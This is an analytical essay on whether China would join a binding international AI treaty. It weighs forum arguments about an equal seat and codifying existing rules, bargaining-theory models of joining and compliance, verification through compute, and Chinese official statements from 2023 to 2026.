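# Would China join an international AI treaty, and on what terms?

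## The question and the two main arguments

An international AI treaty would be a written agreement, binding under international law, that limits or regulates how states and their companies develop artificial intelligence. Most proposals aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most of these, so anyone who wants such a treaty has to ask whether China would join and what it would want in return. They have to ask the same about the United States, because what each government would offer depends on what it expects of the other.

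As of December 2026, no binding global AI treaty has both China and the United States as parties. Both have backed political declarations, which create no legal duties, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which had 28 supporters according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the channel would not limit what either country does with AI. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

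### Why a treaty would need China

The case for needing China is simplest for a treaty that would stop or cap AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to postpone AI far smarter than humans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Trump claims a lead of at least a year and perhaps two, but even then China would catch up fairly soon if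 only the United States paused.

Regulation short of a pause faces a milder version of the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists in Washington apparently fended off a push for AI rules by arguing that strict ones would let China take the lead from the United States. In the same period, the Chinese government retreated from stricter safety proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty as the solution because it would bind both countries at once, so neither would have to go first. Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and uneven will not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for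 AI* (2026).

The argument that an AI agreement needs China applies only to rules that could make a country fall behind in AI development. A group of states could still share reports of AI accidents without China and learn something from them.

Scher and colleagues would enforce their pause through compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Their draft bans training runs using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. The ceiling is therefore about a quarter of what a Chinese developer had already used by 2025, so China would give something up by accepting it.

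Chips are also the main target of US export controls. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips but allows some sales under licence, such as Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", has been the US administration's term for AI since September 2026.) The United States imposes these controls alone, whereas a treaty would need China's consent and would limit American companies too. The Effective Altruism Forum essay proposes that, after a deal, the two countries govern compute on equal terms instead of keeping the present controls.

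Neither government is likely to take the other's word that it is keeping such a bargain, so each would need a way to verify compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations; it does not include punishing them. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which states can locate and inspect. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, disagrees. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If Sacks is right, a Chinese signature would be worth little to Washington, even if Beijing signed sincerely.

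### The 2023 debate

An April 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI risk, contains both of the main arguments for expecting China to join, each in a few sentences. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had just published draft rules on generative AI, which some Western readers took as a sign that Beijing might accept an AI disarmament treaty. A Chinese user with the pen name Lao Mein thought this was wishful and wrote *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) to say so.

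Lao Mein asked readers to imagine a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that a few fringe American scientists wanted treaties limiting AI. A commenter under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* agreed that the friend would dismiss this as dangerous propaganda, but called the reaction unhealthy. The commenter argued that China should see a treaty as a way to persuade the United States to let it catch up, "in a sense, by getting an equal seat at the table", which it would not otherwise get. The equal-seat argument, which comes from this comment, is that China would join an AI treaty that gave it the same standing and decision-making power as the United States.

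The commenter's own claim was weaker, because it concerned what China ought to want. It predicts what China will do only if Chinese leaders see their interests the same way. The argument also partly conflates two kinds of equality. An equal vote on a treaty's governing body would not supply any chips or close a seven-month gap, and a country that cared mainly about the gap might find the vote a poor substitute. Lim (2026) still makes a similar argument in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, published in Singapore's *Straits Times*, which says that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards. That is a more modest goal than a seat in a binding treaty, since states can often ignore a standard.

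Another commenter in the thread made the codification argument. They thought China's answer would depend a lot on the treaty's content, and that if China put its draft guidelines into practice, it might be open to a treaty obliging all companies to follow them. China would then be exporting its own rules, and its firms would have no new requirements to meet. The commenter thought this would also slow AI down. The draft's requirements on training data could prevent anyone from training models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best), and legal liability for whatever a model did would discourage developers further.

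China gives up nothing by accepting a rule that its companies already follow, but no company at the frontier can be following a rule strict enough to prevent GPT-4. Chinese developers have since built models well beyond GPT-4, so the rules they work under do not have the effect the commenter hoped for.

Neither argument explains why China would want limits on AI. A third commenter offered a motive, in what he or she called a cynical case for a treaty. The Communist Party regards near-term AI as a threat to social stability, and American-built AI threatens stability as much as Chinese-built AI does. If Washington offered to block the training of big new models on condition that Beijing did the same, Beijing would plausibly agree. China would only have to stop training such models. Its leaders would not need to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and nobody there would need to work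 on AI safety.

Lao Mein makes his objections in the post and in his answers to comments. He argued against reading anything into the draft rules, because even if all of them became law and the state enforced them strictly, they would only regulate data and training. A country that regulates its nuclear power stations has not shown much willingness to reduce its nuclear weapons. One reader replied that the rules were definitely a signal. They may be, but a limited one. Domestic rules show that a government is willing to burden its own companies, but not whether it would let foreigners inspect those companies or hold back when a rival might not.

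His second objection was that China wants to win. "To tie is to lose," he wrote, and stopping the race now would mean losing it. ChristianKl, another user, asked why, in that case, the Chinese regulator was proposing rules that made large models harder to train. One possible answer, from Lao Mein's own post, is that Beijing saw near-term AI as something to regulate for the sake of stability, but accepting that answer means conceding part of the cynical case. Lao Mein himself wasn't worried about what chatbots could do to stability. He thought machine-written spam and propaganda were not a big issue because people in China must submit their real-life ID before they can post online.

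The third objection was about timing. The treaty proposals were reaching China just as the United States was, in his words, "doing their hardest to cripple our own AI development", and the most the Americans could offer was a promise not to widen the existing gap. To Beijing, a freeze would look like another way to hold China down. Of his objections, this one has probably held up best. Trump has since voiced the same suspicion about China, saying after the September 2026 summit that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

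All three rested on Lao Mein's claim that Beijing listens to Chinese experts, who did not yet think AI risk was a real issue. That may have been fair in April 2023, but it is now out of date. By August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, saw growing evidence in research papers, public statements and government documents that China shared concerns about extreme AI risks. A year later, Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers were tracing the origins of CnAISDA, a Chinese body for AI safety.

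In *AI Safety in China* (May 2023), Lao Mein expected China to demand more than he had previously thought. He wrote that it would accept a treaty restricting AI only if the treaty left it superior in AI, and that it might ask for something as large as American pressure on Taiwan to reunify with the mainland. He added that Beijing was hard to predict, and might agree to AI disarmament within six months, confiscate private chips to build a giant model of its own, or do both.

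Two commenters disagreed. One saw no evidence that China is bent on superiority at any cost, and thought American technology restrictions better explained Chinese suspicion. On that view, the United States could ease the suspicion by verifiably halting its own AI development too, which would show China that the treaty is not an extension of the restrictions. The other commenter claimed some inside knowledge and reported that the Party expects to "win" in a world without advanced AI. If so, a halt everywhere would suit the Party very well, and Lao Mein would be wrong to equate stopping with losing. China would then have a reason to sign that it would lack if it were counting on AI to overtake its rival.

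These exchanges are very weak evidence of what Beijing thinks. The participants were forum users, mostly writing under pen names. One reader complained that the original post had almost no evidence behind it, and Lao Mein himself admitted, "I really don't know what Beijing is going to do." The exchanges are useful because the participants stated the positions clearly enough to test.

### Signing, complying and changing behaviour

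People who ask whether China would join a treaty often have three different questions in mind: whether it would sign, whether it would then comply, and whether the treaty would change what anyone does. The answers can differ. Lao Mein is pessimistic about a treaty, but in his most detailed scenario China signs readily and then doesn't comply. He asked one critic to suppose that Chinese leaders became convinced that Washington believed in AI catastrophe, while their own experts called it Western craziness. In their place, he wrote, he would extract as many concessions as possible, above all Taiwan, and then continue AI research, preferably in secret. The Americans would be unlikely to retaliate by building the very thing they feared.

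*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same distinction more formally, treating a state's decision to join a treaty and its later decision whether to defect as separate choices. An equal seat mainly affects the decision to join. After that, compliance depends on the chance of detection and the consequences of being caught. Finke, who assumes that no party can shut down another's AI development by technical means, thinks the material consequences would be minor for great powers and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

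A treaty can also fail inside a country whose leaders intend to comply with it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, reports that China's two main AI regulators enforce rules selectively and unevenly, through campaigns driven by state or Party priorities. Regulators who apply national law inconsistently may apply a treaty inconsistently too. The essay does not treat this problem as fatal, and cites China's civil nuclear industry, where regulation has by most accounts worked.

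Even perfect compliance with a treaty may mean little if the treaty lacks depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that only wrote down what Chinese companies already do would have no depth for China. Beijing could readily sign it and comply fully, and Chinese AI development would go on as before, except that China would find it harder to loosen its rules later.

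The same text might require substantial changes from American companies. If it carried over Chinese requirements on training data and liability, it would require almost nothing new of Baidu, the Chinese search company, but a good deal of OpenAI. Under the codification argument, then, China could consent easily partly because the burden would fall on the United States, whose president said in September that his country is "not going to be putting on brakes".

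## What bargaining theory says about joining

A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty has to compare the treaty with something. Bargaining theorists use the outside option, which is what a state expects to get if it stays out and no agreement binds it. For a country in a race to build the most powerful AI, a simple version is:

outside option = (1 − P(catastrophe)) × [P(win) × value of winning + P(lose) × value of losing]

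The state joins if the agreement is worth at least this much to it. Winning means gaining a decisive technological lead over the rival. A catastrophe ruins both sides and counts as 0. One example is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Every number in the formula is the government's own estimate, which outsiders may think foolish. "Just because you think it's in our best interest doesn't mean we have to," Lao Mein told a critic in the comments on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*.

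*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, contains a close relative of this formula. They propose AI chips that could prove what their owners had used them for, or block forbidden uses, and they ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement built on such chips. They set the value of mutual cooperation, U(C), at 1 for each side, and the value of losing at 0. U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it is the first to break the agreement. Keeping the agreement pays if:

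U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, a state would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 0.74. Both inputs are rough. U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state content with its present position, so 1.5 is a compromise. The 10% is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the estimate because the respondents had allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate.

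They treat joining as the same decision, except that one country may already be well ahead. They correctly conclude that, given plausible values, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join. But with the values in their own illustration, the leader would stay out, because racing would yield 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 from joining. The risk of catastrophe would have to rise from 10% to about 17% for joining to be the better choice.

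### A worked example

Aarne and Petrie assume that both sides get the same value from cooperating. Letting the shares differ makes it easier to see which country would block which deal. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement removes the risk of catastrophe and is worth 2 in total, which the leader and the laggard can split. Winning the race is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the leader wins with probability 0.8.

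At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the leader expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 from racing and the laggard expects 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32. An agreement is worth 2 in total, which is more than their combined 1.60 from racing, so some split would leave both better off. The leader would reject an equal split, because it would get only 1. It would accept an equal split if the risk were above 37.5%. At 40%, for example, the leader expects 0.96 from racing and the laggard expects 0.24, so both would do better with an equal split.

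Now suppose the treaty freezes the present gap and is worth 1.7 to the leader and 0.3 to the laggard. At a 20% risk, the laggard refuses because racing is worth 0.32. At a 40% risk, it accepts the same terms because racing is now worth less than 0.3.

| Risk of catastrophe | Leader needs | Laggard needs | Equal split (1 and 1) | Frozen gap (1.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.32 | Leader refuses | Laggard refuses |
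| 40% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Both accept | Both accept |

In this model, all the gain from agreeing comes from lowering the risk of catastrophe. Without that risk, the race would only decide who got the 2, and one side could gain from a deal only if the other lost. Fuller models include other sources of gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which stopping also saves development costs, so an agreement can make both countries better off without changing their shares of strategic control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a Frontrunner and a Laggard in which the costs of racing can outweigh the benefits of winning. Above certain cost thresholds, stopping is in each state's own interest.

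Optimism about winning can make a deal impossible. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and China thinks it has a 50% chance. At a 20% risk, they need 1.28 and 0.80 to accept a deal, which adds up to more than there is to share, so any split would give at least one of them less than it expects to get without a deal. At a 40% risk, they need only 0.96 and 0.60, and a deal is possible.

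Disagreement about the danger is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Suppose the leader sees a 40% risk of catastrophe and the laggard sees none. The laggard needs 0.40 and the leader 0.96, which still leaves plenty of room for an agreement, and the leader would concede up to 1.04 to get one. The sceptic therefore has the stronger bargaining position. This fits Lao Mein's scenario, in which Beijing thinks the American fear is crazy and demands large concessions for going along with it. Finke assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share a belief in the danger. That may be reasonable once talks are under way, but a state might also negotiate because it expects concessions from the other side.

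### What an equal seat is worth

In the example, the laggard accepts an equal share at any level of risk, because it would need only 0.40 even with no risk and an equal share is worth 1. If an equal seat meant an equal share, the equal-seat argument would be right about China, and the difficulty would be in Washington.

Aarne and Petrie draw a similar conclusion from their own model. They write that if the leading country doesn't want an equal agreement, the laggard could offer concessions until it does. These concessions are side payments, which are money, technology or other benefits given to a state in return for joining. In the model, at a 20% risk, the leader would accept an equal treaty only if the laggard added at least 0.28 in other benefits, perhaps in trade. A country that wants its rival to give up a lead may therefore have to compensate it, although people tend to picture side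 payments going the other way, as when developing countries received money under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

However, an equal seat does not guarantee an equal share, because it could mean equal votes, equal limits or equal capability. These are worth very different amounts to China.

The value of a vote depends on what the voters can decide, so a vote on a purely advisory body is worth little. Aarne and Petrie consider a much stronger arrangement, in which AI chips stop working unless certain governments keep approving the rules built into them. Any government whose approval was essential could extract large concessions by threatening to shut down the whole industry. Beijing would have good reason to want such a vote, and Washington would have equally good reason not to grant it. Major states would probably refuse any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research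 indefinitely.

Equal limits can leave the countries very unequal. A ban on all new frontier training would bind both but let the leader keep its lead, so for China this may be the treaty worth 0.3. Washington could describe the ban as perfectly fair and Beijing could describe it as a way to hold China down, and the text would support both descriptions.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that a treaty could let China catch up to equal capability, which would require the United States to wait. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader. The follower slows down as the gap closes because there is less left to learn, so it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. An American president would have to defend a year-long pause while China kept building. In the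 worked example, the leader would refuse at a 20% risk and accept at 40%, but only if it believed the risk was that high.

Lao Mein would reject this analysis because "to tie is to lose". Taken literally, that means a tie is worth 0 to China, the same as losing, so no offer of parity could ever attract it. Even at a 99% risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth 0.004 to the laggard in the example, which is more than a tie. It is hard to believe that any government would take that bet. A more plausible reading is that a tie is worth something to China, but much less than half the total. In that case, a treaty worth 0.3 becomes acceptable once the risk of catastrophe passes 25%.

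This turning point depends on the assumption that losing is worth nothing to China. If coming second to the United States were worth 0.5, because a country can live tolerably well in second place, China's outside option would be 0.64 at a 20% risk and 0.48 at 40%, and it would refuse an offer of 0.3 in both cases. So a Chinese leader who fears losing less may be harder to bring into a treaty.

The slogan may also express a concern with relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival. Many scholars of international relations think this concern often prevents cooperation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) defines the problem more narrowly, as arising only if at least one state would refuse every possible division of the benefits because it fears that the other will grow stronger under the deal and use its strength for threats or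 extortion. On this view, the stronger state cannot credibly promise not to use its strength this way later. Fearon found little evidence of such fears in studies of trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan, where governments seemed mainly to want better terms.

A lead in AI might bring military power, so Beijing may worry about what Washington would do with a lead that a treaty froze in place. Equal votes on a governing body would not remove that worry unless the body could stop the United States from using its lead. Shrinking the lead would reassure Beijing more than equal votes would.

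### Asking for what states already do

The codification argument avoids the problem of shares by asking nothing new of China. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a good deal of support for it, though not the kind that an advocate of strict AI limits would want. The paper responds to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement, and who inferred that enforcement does not matter much. It accepts the observation but rejects the inference, because states choose which treaties to make and mostly choose ones that require only modest departures from what they would have done anyway.

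They compared this to a school board member who favours cuts to music funding. She finds about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district as in a rival district that made no cuts. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. The difficulty of the music corresponds to the depth of a treaty.

Their model of two trading states shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Each state starts with a 100% tariff. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. To sustain a cut of 5%, each side needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut larger than about 37%.

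The history of arms control fits this fairly well. The first SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union (1972) froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those they had started. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and Japan broke it systematically. The exceptions are the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and made deep cuts to strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War, which had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties.

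If this pattern carries over to AI, China would probably join and comply with a treaty made up of its existing rules. But the same is true of almost any country and its existing rules, so China's signature would be almost no evidence of whether it would accept a limit that hurt its interests. Such a treaty might also achieve little. Negotiators of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept increasing.

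A codified treaty can still matter if it binds the rival. A commenter under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* imagined how a Chinese scientist might sell the idea to a friend in the Politburo. The scientist would point out that American researchers were calling for a halt to training larger models, and that China could support them to slow American development. China could also push for a treaty that made its own regulator's recommendations binding on other countries. This pitch is much better than the one Lao Mein imagined, because it offers Beijing something it wants.

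A treaty that requires nothing new of Chinese companies offers Washington less than it offers Beijing. Suppose it slows American companies enough to cut the US chance of winning the race from 80% to 70%. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, China's expected payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.48 and America's falls from 1.28 to 1.12, so China signs and the United States does not. Washington would join only if the rules also cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 8.5%. It would be surprising if rules that demanded so little of Chinese companies reduced the risk that much. If companies in both countries already follow the rules, Washington has less reason to object, but then the treaty changes little in either country.

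Codification can also matter by making rules hard to reverse. A treaty's depth is measured against what states would have done without it, so it can grow over time. A ceiling on training compute set at this year's level would require nothing of anyone today, but in three years it might be a severe restriction, because companies would otherwise have gone far beyond it. Chinese regulators can relax a domestic rule on their own, but to relax a treaty rule they would have to persuade the other parties or defy them. Other governments would value that assurance, but it would also give Beijing a reason to hesitate before codifying a rule it already follows.

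Treaties can also require companies to do something new. For more than two decades after 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 negotiators switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. These were expensive, and owners had strong reasons not to install them, yet compliance became almost perfect. An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its owner some $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues use the case to show that deep rules can work when someone can check compliance and punish violations. For AI, this suggests looking for rules about things inspectors can count, such as chips, even if those rules are new to Chinese companies.

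Downs and colleagues suggest that small groups of states can sometimes set and enforce stricter rules than large ones, although they are not sure that this trade-off between size and strictness is real. If it is, an agreement between just the United States and China could be stricter than one that every UN member had to accept.

### Holding out for better terms

Two governments that both prefer some deal to no deal can still fail to reach one for years. Fearon models cooperation in two stages. In the bargaining stage, there are two possible deals and each state prefers a different one, so each waits for the other to give way even though the delay hurts it. In the enforcement stage, they have to keep the deal, although each could gain for a while by cheating.

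Take enforcement first. Let z be what one state gets from the deal and 1 − z what the other gets. The gain from cheating while the other side cooperates is a, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses when cooperation breaks down. Δ is how long it takes to detect cheating and respond, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future, so that a patient state has a low r. If any cheating ends cooperation for good, the deal holds when:

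rΔ ≤ the smaller of ln[(a + c₁) / (a − z)] and ln[(a + c₂) / (a − (1 − z))]

Deals are therefore more likely to last when the states are patient and can detect cheating quickly. Between equally powerful states, deals are also more likely to last when the shares are close to even, because a state with a poor share has more reason to renege. The frozen-gap treaty has this weakness. If Beijing signed it believing the risk of catastrophe was 40% and later lowered its estimate to 20%, it would be better off outside the treaty.

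Patience makes a deal easier to enforce but slower to reach. If a deal will last for decades, a government that gets its preferred version will benefit for decades, so a patient government will hold out a long time for it. In the equilibria with delay, the average wait is (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]), where x is a state's payoff from the deal it prefers, y is its payoff from the deal the other side prefers, and r is the discount rate. In Fearon's example, each state's preferred deal is worth 20% more to it than the other deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. If leaders discounted the future by only 2% a year, the average wait would be five years.

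Many proposed AI agreements are meant to last, since they would govern a technology that may decide which country is more powerful. According to bargaining theory, this gives both governments a reason to fight over every clause. A pause of fixed length should be easier to agree on, because Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperating last only a short time. The danger of the AI race should also make agreement easier, because states accept less favorable terms when each month of delay carries a risk of catastrophe.

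The side that loses less by waiting has more bargaining power. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. An American president who expected to pull further ahead in AI could reason the same way, as could a Chinese leader who expected to catch up. If both expected time to help them, neither would hurry to agree. Finke also thinks each side's incentives to enter an agreement may be sensitive to the size of the gap.

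The theory of enforcement assumes that the victim of cheating can retaliate, and an AI race may also break this assumption. Fearon notes that it can fail in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can eliminate its opponents in one move. If secret AI development could produce a decisive lead, a threat to resume the race afterwards would come too late, so the other side would have to discover the cheating while it could still catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* applies two tests to a pause: whether each country does better inside the agreement, and whether the threat of a response deters cheating. In its example, where the leader has a 12-month window, voluntary cooperation can last through month 18.9. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a much longer pause, in which the United States and China would stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

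### Offers that cost nothing

If governments think nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain over it seriously. Fearon expects them instead to discuss how to make monitoring possible, to sign vague agreements for other political purposes, or not to talk at all. Much of the arms-control diplomacy of the 1950s was of this kind. The 1955 "Open Skies" proposal would have allowed each superpower to fly over the other's territory. Dulles backed it largely to deflect public pressure while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well.

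Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it. Offering a treaty that one expects the other side to refuse is a good example, even if the offer is sincere. In the worked example at a 20% risk, the laggard could sincerely propose equal capability and lose nothing when the leader declined. Observers would learn only that the laggard prefers 1 to 0.32, not whether it would accept 0.5. A leader could likewise propose a freeze with inspections that it knew the laggard would find intolerable, then blame the laggard for the lack of a treaty.

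A refusal to accept inspections can also be hard to interpret, because a government may fear spying rather than plan to cheat. The Soviets turned down on-site inspections, which could easily look to Washington like a wish to cheat. But when the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev replied that if there is cheese in the room and a mouse comes in, you cannot stop the mouse from going for the cheese. China might refuse inspections of its data centres because it too fears spying, so the refusal alone would not show whether it meant to comply.

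Better evidence comes from actions that would hurt the government's interests if it were insincere. Examples would be admitting foreign inspectors before a treaty exists or stopping a large training run while the rival continues. An offer that the other side might well take is also some evidence, because the government making it has to be ready to accept the result. Serious bargaining over nuclear weapons began on subjects where each side could check what the other was doing. Atmospheric tests were easy to detect, so the 1963 test ban needed no inspectors, and satellites later let each side count the other's missile launchers.

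### Approval at home

This section has so far treated each country as a single decision-maker. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation as a game played at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with domestic groups. In his terms, a country's win-set is the set of agreements that its domestic groups would approve. A deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

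Putnam counts as approval any process, democratic or not, by which people who could block an agreement let it pass. His example is the Japanese military, which had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. In China, those with that power might be senior Party figures, ministries, the armed forces and perhaps the big technology companies. They don't vote in public, so foreigners have trouble telling how large the Chinese win-set is.

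The American process is easier to see, since a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. American negotiators can use this requirement to resist concessions. In the Panama Canal talks, they could tell the Panamanians that any new treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. A Chinese negotiator whose leaders appear able to approve whatever they like cannot make that argument, so the Americans may press for more.

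The same rule makes American promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes between a government that breaks its word on purpose and one that cannot deliver because people at home refuse. American negotiators could not deliver after the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, because Congress declined to abolish a customs rule that they had agreed to give up. Beijing would have to consider whether the Senate would reject an AI treaty after China had made concessions. It could protect itself by insisting that both countries act at the same time, or that Washington go first.

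Domestic divisions can also make agreement easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan pledged faster growth and the United States promised to let oil prices rise. The foreign pressure worked because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy and used the pressure to get it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed".

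Bargaining theory improves on both of the main arguments about China. China's decision may depend on whether some powerful group in Beijing wants limits on AI for its own reasons, such as the fear of instability described in the cynical case on LessWrong, and would find a treaty useful against its domestic opponents. An equal seat could help that group present the treaty as an achievement instead of a surrender. Existing rules could also help by making the treaty look like a continuation of Chinese policy. Neither would help much if no such group existed.

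### What the models leave out

Aarne and Petrie admit that their model is crude. It treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most states would presumably rather be conquered by a rival than destroyed by AI. Correcting this makes cheating more attractive, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. The model also allows only two choices, keeping the agreement or breaking it, whereas real governments have many options in between, from refusing a single inspection to running a secret data centre.

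The worked example assumes that an agreement removes the danger completely. If a treaty left a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would be worth only 1.8 in total. With a 20% risk from racing, the gain from agreeing would then fall by half, from 0.40 to 0.20. The example also assumes that negotiators can divide the benefits as finely as they like. Money can be divided that way, but a lead in AI may not be, and there may be no clause that moves exactly 0.28 from one country to the other.

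Both models have only two players. If developers elsewhere kept developing AI, a deal between China and the United States would be worth less to both countries, and they might demand that others join first. The models also leave out the companies, which may know much more than their governments about how close they are to a breakthrough.

The biggest omission is how governments estimate the risk of catastrophe and their chance of winning. They form these views from what scientists tell them, from accidents, and from watching the other side, and the views can change quickly. In the example, the laggard refuses a frozen gap when it puts the risk at 20% but accepts one at 30%, without any new offer from Washington. Whether Beijing is near such a turning point depends on what its leaders and their advisers believe.

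## What Chinese officials and experts say they want

Chinese officials' public requests have hardly changed since 2023. They want the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, with a say for every country, and they want the United States to stop restricting the technology China can buy. They do not offer to limit China's own AI development in any of the main texts. Foreigners can read these requests, but they cannot observe how likely Chinese leaders think an AI catastrophe is.

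### The official position from 2023 to 2026

Most of China's position was in place by 18 July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then its ambassador to the UN, spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI. He warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said that humans must be able to press a stop button at critical moments (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He supported a central coordinating role for the UN and more decision-making rights for developing countries. He also accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony. Days earlier, Beijing had issued domestic rules that were more favorable to AI developers, the South China Morning Post reported in *China hits out at 'a certain country'*.

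In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's UN mission then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries, and for decisions by consensus. It also supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. No other major Chinese text comes closer to proposing a treaty body, but supporting discussions commits China to very little.

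The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, appeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI, and they cover digital infrastructure, data, open-source software, and the use of AI in factories and hospitals. The tenth point, on safety, covers risk assessment, emergency response and information sharing, but sets no thresholds or deadlines. Two months later, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI and that countries should oppose unilateralism and protectionism, according to the ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

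Xi opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) began with openness and innovation before turning to risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, repeated most of these points in Xi'an with the UN's deputy secretary-general present. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) added that some AI models were said to be capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

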